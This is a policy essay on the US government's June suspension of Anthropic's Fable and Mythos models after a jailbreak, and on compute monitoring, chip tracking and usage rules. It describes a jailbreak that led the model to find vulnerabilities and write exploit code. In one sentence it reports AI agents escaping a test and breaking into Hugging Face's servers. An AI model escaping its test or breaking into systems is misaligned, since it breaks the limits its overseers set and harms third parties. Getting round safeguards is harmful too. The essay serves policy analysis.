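On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. The letter required the company to obtain an "individually validated export license" before giving any foreign national anywhere access to either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

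As written, the letter allowed Americans to keep using both models. But the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it applied immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records, put the time to comply at ninety minutes in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

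The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry.

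Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave a fuller account. The finding came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also makes its own models. They had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that code, and writing an exploit sounds more serious than fixing bugs. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write it. If those tests were fair, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the result.

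The government has said much less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. S&P Global reported Kessler as saying that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When pressed on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since a strong safeguard on a very dangerous model may still leave too much risk. Without CAISI's own report, outsiders cannot tell whether its testers advised the suspension.

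The jailbreak also explains only the part of the order that suspended Fable. It was a way around Fable's safeguards, and Mythos had fewer safeguards to get around. A reason for suspending Mythos would have to concern the organisations that held it or the model's abilities, and the department gave no such reason in public. The security teams that used Mythos to find flaws before attackers did had to work without it for two weeks.

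On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly worse for customers.

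Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks and misuse to the government quickly, provide staff and a significant amount of compute for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. It presented these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. In a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW described, Lutnick gave these commitments as the reason for lifting the restrictions. A permission that officials grant after the applicant accepts conditions is very close to a licence. The conditions were also expensive, and a start-up with one model and forty employees probably could not spare the engineers and computing power to meet them, as Anthropic could.

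### The legal authority for the directive

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS inform an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The department can send one privately and without warning, which makes it much faster than writing a rule.

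The statute gives the government a fair argument. Its examples of interim controls include telling a person that a licence is required, as Lutnick did. But it provides for controls on technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. The directive's validity on this ground therefore depends partly on whether Commerce had properly identified the technology in these models.

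The regulation, Section 744.22, fits less well. It concerns the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. A belief that Chinese intelligence might exploit a jailbreak could justify a control aimed at such users, but it less clearly justifies barring a French engineer on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

Both grounds also assume that letting someone use a hosted model is an export. American law treats some disclosures inside the country as "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, that counts as an export to the engineer's country. But a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server.

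An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the models' answers could be the export, since the company plainly releases those to the user. It finds that this theory doesn't match the letter, which required a licence for the two models and identified no controlled outputs. BIS had also said earlier that potential access to something does not alone count as a release of it. The essay discusses a more regular route, in which Commerce would add the models to its list of controlled items.

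These objections look strong, but Commerce lifted the controls before any court had ruled on the objections, and a court might have been slow to intervene anyway. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Companies could still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials had exceeded the statute altogether, but judges tend to defer when the government invokes national security. Customers who lost access might not have been able to sue at all. In thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks who outside the AI laboratories would have standing to bring a First Amendment case.

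### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI did not receive a public order. On June 26, the day some organisations got Mythos back, it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said it was doing so at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" on social media, because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

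The delay lasted 12 days, well within the 30 that the executive order allowed, and OpenAI could begin earning money from some customers in the meantime. As far as the public knows, no law required the delay. But officials had just taken Anthropic's best model off the market, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this served as an implicit threat to every other developer. It is an inference that the threat motivated OpenAI, which may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its own government contracts. Still, OpenAI acted as if it needed permission when it delayed a planned launch, announced that it was unhappy about the delay and waited for clearance.

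### The August framework

Officials met the August 1 deadline for the framework that section 3(b) required, but the administration did not publish it. On August 3, an unnamed White House official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to take part. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

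The public's knowledge of the framework therefore comes from leaks. The fullest account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either phrase. "National security" could cover much more than the hacking skills that the order's benchmark measures. Developers hand over a model for up to 30 days when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.

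During those 30 days the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. This partly closes the loophole for internal use in most licensing proposals. The need for this was clear by August, because an unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in a July attack in which AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But companies submit a model only when it is almost finished. By then they may have used earlier versions internally for months, and nothing in the reports suggests that the framework restricts this.

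The framework leaves out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed this to POLITICO, and notes that such models did not yet match the best American ones. The exemption seems backwards for safety, since publishing weights is irreversible. But there is a practical case for it, because the open models that worry Washington most come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and Chinese companies would be very unlikely to submit their work to the NSA. A voluntary American review of open models would therefore have delayed only American developers.

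Those developers are not sure that the exemption helps them. They face fewer obstacles than the leading companies, which should make it easier to catch up, but Nolan found some who feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had approved. A hospital or bank that has to justify its choice of supplier might well prefer an approved model. The smaller firms were not at the meeting, and they could judge this risk better if they knew what the review involved.

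More than two dozen organisations asked the White House in a September letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The groups disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, but they argued together that secrecy could entrench the most powerful laboratories.

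Protect Democracy requested the documents from four agencies on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records, and sued on September 1. It asked for the text, the terms, the names of participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

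A newer document is public but covers a different subject. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the AI safety accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a decision to stick with self-regulation, a description that is hard to reconcile with a government review before release. Two weeks after the accord, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unknown which models the review covered, who had seen the framework, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

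### Applying the test

Anthropic could not lawfully refuse the June directive. A wilful breach of the export statute can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Assuming the directive was valid, it legally required a licence for access by foreign users. Because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, the directive had the same effect on Americans, even though it didn't legally require a licence for them.

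No developer is publicly known to have refused the review itself. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that companies that do not submit to the tests will likely face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't quite show this, because Anthropic had spent weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government, and the framework did not yet exist. The case does show that a company can cooperate and still lose its product three days after releasing it, which may be worse for developers.

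Developers still have reason to fear a penalty for refusing. In February the Defense Department had named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export directive, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But the suspicion that officials would use some other law to punish a refusal can be enough to make a developer agree to a "voluntary" request.

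The second question is whether a developer could know the standard, and in June it could not. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, argued that even the administration did not know what would satisfy it. The August framework may have helped the companies that have read it, but reports of undefined terms suggest that it didn't help much. A developer outside the process knows even less, and can't tell whether its next model will count as covered or what safeguards to build while it can still build them cheaply.

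Anthropic had no real way to appeal either. Export rules let a company ask the head of BIS to reconsider an action, but that was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. Anthropic negotiated instead, and this worked, probably faster than a lawsuit would have. But negotiation works best for a company with well-known executives, lobbyists and something to offer in return. Nobody has reported any right of appeal in the August framework.

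The June directive was a real licence requirement for foreign users, and OpenAI's delay looks like the result of a de facto one. There is less evidence about the review since August, which may have become a routine consultation that a confident company could decline. Until a company declines or the administration publishes the terms, developers have good reason to treat the review as compulsory.

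### The case for acting fast

The administration says that its review is voluntary and that Commerce acted on its own assessment of the risk. Kessler also said that sending an "is informed" letter and issuing a licence are separate processes. That is correct but doesn't resolve the critics' objection, because the purpose of the letter was to tell Anthropic that it now needed a licence.

A better defence is that the government may need to act quickly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export attorney, calls the government's case persuasive. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreign users dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. During a month's wait for a hearing, attackers could target hospitals or power companies. Suspending access to a hosted model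 takes effect at once and is easy to reverse.

This justifies the first evening better than the two and a half weeks that followed. Once access had stopped, the urgent danger was over, and officials could have given their reasons in writing, at least to Anthropic. The central factual question was whether other public models could do the same thing. That is not especially hard to test, and Anthropic says it had confirmed on the first day that other models could match what it had seen.

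The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president holding this power alone and in secret. Its example is an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic one. No such case has been reported, but with an unpublished list of partners, one could go unnoticed. The Center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

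Londoño is more hostile to regulation and thinks approval by an agency like the FDA is a bad way to govern AI. But he considers the present system worse in some respects, because the FDA at least follows an established process, decides on technical grounds and answers to Congress. He too wants a statute, but with narrower powers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published in October, Londoño (2026) welcomed the September accord as in many ways a positive step, but noted that it left other governance questions unanswered.

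Anthropic's position is close to the Center's. On the night of the suspension, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large developer risks little by saying so, and might do well under a demanding statute. But published rules would help its smaller competitors more, since they don't attend White House meetings and have no other way to learn what officials want.

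Some secrecy would remain even under such a statute. If the NSA published its exact hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. These risks justify classifying the benchmark, as the executive order does, but they don't justify hiding the deadline for a decision, the name of the official who makes it or the way to contest it.

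## Monitoring of computing power

Licences and reviews apply only to models officials know about. Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to come forward, so a company could avoid the government by keeping quiet. Compute monitoring could reveal a large training project even if its owner does not disclose it.

### Why regulators watch chips

Chips are harder to hide and share than datasets or training methods, which anyone can copy in seconds and send abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons compute is attractive to regulators: they can detect it, keep people from getting it, and count it.

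AI training can be detected because it uses a great deal of electricity for weeks. Training BLOOM, a language model built by volunteers, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, rated at 700 watts each, would draw more than 40 times as much. The power company already meters this electricity, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. But an inspector can't tell from power use what the chips are doing, because a climate simulation can look much the same.

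Exclusion is possible because so few companies make the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacture and ASML in chipmaking machines, all based in the United States or places friendly to it. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule can cover them without affecting phones and cars. Because the industry is so concentrated, the United States and a few partners would do most of the monitoring, and everyone else would be subject to it.

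### Reports from developers

Under the lightest form of monitoring, developers report their own large training runs, as the EU's AI Act requires above 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Both relied on developers to count their own operations. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent technical way to check these figures or find undeclared runs.

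Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations in 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

| | 10^25 operations (EU) | 10^26 operations (US, revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Time with 10,000 chips | 29 days | 289 days |
| Time with 100,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days |
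| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $14 million | $139 million |

Renting more chips shortens the run but doesn't change the bill if the larger cluster works as efficiently. The bill covers only one successful run, not failed experiments or salaries, which is partly why it is far below the billions that Konwinski gives for the full cost of a new frontier model.

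The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, close to what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, used the same $2 rental price to estimate the cost of its V3 model that year. Both figures are old by industry standards, and newer chips are faster but usually cost more to rent. With 10,000 chips that were two and a half times as fast at twice the rent, reaching the EU threshold would take only 12 days and cost $11 million. The order of magnitude matters more than the exact price. A well-funded start-up can afford to cross the EU threshold, but most could not have afforded to cross the American one.

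Training BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, about 6% of the EU threshold, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10^25, exceeded the European threshold but not the American one. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically used more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. Running that many for three months at the speed assumed here would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both thresholds. So the American threshold would have applied to the leading laboratories and hardly anyone else, while the European one also applies to companies trying to catch up with them.

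The 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations a second with fast connections between the chips. Ten thousand H100s have a tenth of that capacity. A patient developer could therefore have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on a cluster too small to report, and officials would have depended entirely on the developer's account of the training run.

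### Records and identity checks at cloud companies

A cloud company knows more about its customers than a regulator would learn from a developer's report. It has to record which chips each customer used and for how long so that it can bill them. It can also see how the chips were connected, how much power they drew and how much data passed between them. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such signals, and it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. The most important case is customers who try to disguise their work, and nobody has tested the software systematically on them.

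Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. In the example above, the EU threshold comes to 6.9 million chip-hours, so a company might ask questions at 3.5 million. It wouldn't need to read the customer's files or code. But it couldn't tell from the total whether the customer was training a new model or running a popular chatbot, because answering users' questions also takes chip-hours.

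Customer identity checks link these totals to named customers. The cloud company asks who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for, much as a bank does before opening a large account. This catches careless offenders, while others have to set up front companies to avoid detection. A customer can also split its work among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND model in which BLOOM's training could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. Each provider would see only modest use, and only a record shared among providers would show the full training run.

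Splitting a training run across data centres used to be slow because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need far less data exchange. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several locations, synchronised its copies only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models. If it can, a regulator will have no single data centre to inspect.

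American law does not yet generally require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* says companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. An official quoted by BIS said the aim was to stop foreign attackers "from using our own cloud infrastructure". According to Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal rested on two executive orders. Trump later revoked one of them. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March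 2025. The department does not seem to have issued a final version.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using chips remotely in a third country. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would take more than a year to reach even the EU threshold.

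The rule is an export control, but in practice it makes data centres find out who ultimately owns their customers. It also counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer over several connected sites. If three unrelated operators served the same customer, each would still see only its own share of that customer's computing.

### Checks inside the chip

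Cloud records don't cover companies that own their chips or chips that have been smuggled out of a data center. Several proposals would therefore make the chip itself produce the evidence.

The simplest method is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within four milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow answer is much less conclusive, because either a smuggled chip or a busy network could cause it. An attacker who extracted the key could also answer from Singapore while the chip ran somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen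 servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. One stronger design, by James Petrie, spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each uses up to 40,000 transistors, so together they use at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it checks everything that goes into or out of the AI chip.

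A digital licence limits how many operations a chip can perform. The regulator signs a file that allows a set number, and the chip needs another file once it has used them up. For example, 10,000 chips with an allowance of 10^21 operations each could complete one training run of 10^25 and then stop. Under a less strict version that RAND has described, a chip with an expired licence would keep running at 1% of its normal performance.

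Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from those that governments or companies could deploy now to those still speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

| Mechanism | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | A large training run and its declared size | Undeclared runs, and what the model can do | Deployable now |
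| Cloud usage records | Chip-hours, power and network traffic per customer | Privately owned chips, and work at other providers | Deployable now |
| Identity check in the cloud | Owners, managers and stated purpose | A front company's real owner, or a false purpose | Near term |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and for what | Near term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
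| Metering in the chip | How many operations it has performed | Whether they trained a model or served users | Needs research |
| Licence enforced by the chip | Whether the chip has permission to run | What it computes within its allowance | Needs research |
| Training that several parties must approve | That all of them agreed to a run | Runs on chips outside the system | Speculative |

Identity checks rank below usage records because providers would have to coordinate, although any one provider could start now. Physical inspection of data centres is also possible now, but inspectors can't watch every site continuously. Mechanisms that could give a distrustful foreign government stronger proof tend to be less ready for use.

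Chip-level metering would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, metered chips would become widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. By then China may be making competitive chips without American meters. Owners would also have physical possession of the chips for years, and some would try to break the protections. Ansari thinks it would be enough to make cheating more expensive for companies than compliance, and to ensure that tampering by a state leaves traces an inspector can find.

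### The Chip Security Act

Congress has concentrated on the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of American AI chips to China. Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it in June as an amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software that answers location pings, regular inspections, or written assurances from an American company that it still controls the chips. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

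The choice of mechanism affects who bears the burden of compliance. A large American cloud company could vouch for its data centres in Europe or Asia, while a local competitor there would have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable, or accept inspections or pings. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, so the proposal would not help officials find undeclared training runs there.

The chip industry has opposed the idea. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and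 didn't respond to a request for comment. Foster's account fits the engineering literature, which describes software location checks as feasible, though this doesn't establish that they would work reliably on every exported chip.

Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March provides for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. A smuggler who knew the date could bring the chips back for the day. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

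By July, negotiators were planning to add the act and two other chip measures to the Senate's defence bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it would further restrict China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill was not yet law, and its terms may differ from those of the June amendment.

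### Do thresholds still identify dangerous models?

A compute threshold is useful only if models that took more compute are more dangerous. That link weakens as developers learn to reach the same performance with less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months. If language models improved at the same rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce would take 10^25, the EU threshold, about two and a half years later. Soon afterwards, a developer could reproduce it without crossing the threshold.

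Pilz and colleagues also give the best reply. Greater efficiency lets small developers reach an old level of performance, but it also lets large developers reach a new level on their existing budgets. New dangers should therefore still appear first among the biggest spenders, whom a threshold catches. This justifies a threshold as an early warning, but a threshold, like a licence, can't keep a known ability away from criminals for long.

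Changes in developers' use of compute also make the threshold hard to update. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, which would exempt many newcomers, but also models that regulators considered worrying when they set the original threshold. Lowering it to cover efficient models would bring in start-ups and universities that have nothing dangerous to report. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but it has no formula for deciding when to do so.

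Developers can also deliberately keep a model below the threshold. Ansari describes a scheme in which a company trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that it sells. A rule that applied to all training, not just to models on sale, would cover the teacher. A company that fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model would be harder to catch, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

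Computation at the time of use is a bigger problem, because it happens after the threshold has been applied. A model can often solve a harder problem if it has more time to reason or makes many attempts and combines them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a small open model with about 4 billion parameters that used these methods to match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini on some tasks. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally better Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Better software around a model has a similar effect. For example, an agent with a code browser and a debugger can find flaws that the model alone would miss.

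Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want to keep controls on models and add others, including oversight of the cloud services on which people run the models. Cloud oversight is a reasonable answer to very heavy use. An attacker who needs thousands of chips for a month will probably have to rent them, and the provider will notice the chip-hours even if no training takes place. But someone planning an attack that takes only twenty chips and a weekend will look like any other customer.

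### Trade secrets and security

Usage records can reveal commercially sensitive information. A sudden rise in chip-hours suggests that a company is training its next model, and the number of chips gives a rough idea of the model's size. The risk is greater for newcomers, which may be renting from a rival that already has their billing data. A reporting law might also give that rival details of their owners, purpose and future plans, and require it to send a copy to a government office, which could be hacked.

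Regulators can protect confidential information partly by collecting less of it. A provider could report only that a customer has passed a computing threshold and keep the detailed records to itself. Regulators could go further and check a developer's claims without seeing the model. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and computes a short digital fingerprint of each. It sends the inspector only the fingerprints, which can't be turned back into the weights. Later the inspector picks a stretch of the training at random, and the developer repeats it on computers that both sides trust. If the fingerprint of the result matches the one originally sent for the end of that stretch, the developer has probably described that part of the training honestly.

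*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six separate ways to check such claims. One uses security features in the chip, two attach devices that record network traffic or power use, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each makes up for some weaknesses of the others. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but developers could probably get round the technical ones until much more research is done. Ansari notes that the protected computing mode on existing AI chips worked for single-chip jobs, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once. The privacy-preserving checks are therefore a serious reply to the objection, but for now a regulator that wants detailed evidence will mostly have to see confidential data.

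Chip checks could also create new security holes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* recalls the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip built to let the government listen in. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper gave officials access to what people said, while a location check needs only a signed reply from the chip. Still, any function that outsiders can reach over a network is a possible target for attackers, and a flaw in a standard mechanism could affect every exported chip.

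### From watching to shutting off

The hardest objection to answer is that later governments could turn monitoring into control. A meter that counts a chip's operations needs only a small addition to stop the chip at a limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine caps on operations, expiring licences and a worldwide register of chips to halt dangerous training. They see it as protection against catastrophe, but a hospital in Brazil might worry that a foreign official could switch off its computers during a trade dispute.

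The June version of the Chip Security Act is meant to address this fear. It says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. But this statement does not forbid Commerce from requiring them. After two years the department would have to consider improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and it could then make some of them compulsory.

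A promise to leave kill switches out of chips deals with only part of the problem, because officials and companies can deny access without them. Once officials know where each chip is and who uses it, they can refuse the owner's next order or stop the supplier from providing repairs. Cloud companies can already close an account in minutes. Better monitoring makes all of these steps more precise, which helps against smugglers but does harm when the target is a political opponent.

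Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through a monitoring tool. Petrie and others would require approval from a majority of a chosen group of governments. These are sensible safeguards, but Ansari rates cryptographic systems that would enforce joint approval of training runs as speculative, and nobody has built a prototype. Location checks could be in use years before such systems. Until the technical safeguard exists, ordinary law would have to provide the protection, through measures such as a published list of permitted uses, a court order before any shutdown, and an expiry date for the powers. Foreign owners might doubt that an American court would protect them.

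Monitoring can also widen access. American export controls often apply to whole countries because officials can't tell an honest buyer from a smuggler. The November rule, for example, added licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries because of the risk of diversion. A Malaysian data centre that could prove where its chips were would have a stronger case for buying more. The June amendment calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't guarantee them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in the checks before removing existing controls, so the data centre could face both monitoring and the licence requirement.

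## Identity checks, usage logs and limits on purpose

Records of chip use show how much computing power a customer bought, but not what the customer asked a model to do. Usage mandates cover what customers do with a model by setting conditions on who the user is, what the operator records, and which purposes the operator allows. These conditions can come from a law, a government contract or a company's own terms.

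| Source | Who the user is | What the operator records | Which purposes are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | British age checks for services that can produce pornography | EU duty to keep logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, which does not apply yet | EU ban on social scoring |
| Government contract | Security clearance for staff who use classified systems | Access logs that American agencies require from cloud suppliers | Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the Defense Department would not accept |
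| Company terms | Anthropic's request for a passport and a selfie | Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts | Bans on fraud and cyberattacks |

The source of a condition determines what a user can do about it. Legislators have to publish a law, and courts can strike it down, whereas a company can change its terms quickly, and a customer who dislikes them can complain or leave. Most conditions that users of frontier models face today are company terms.

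### One request, from account to ban

Suppose a freelance programmer wants to use Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to the model that the US government suspended in June, to look for flaws in a client's payment software.

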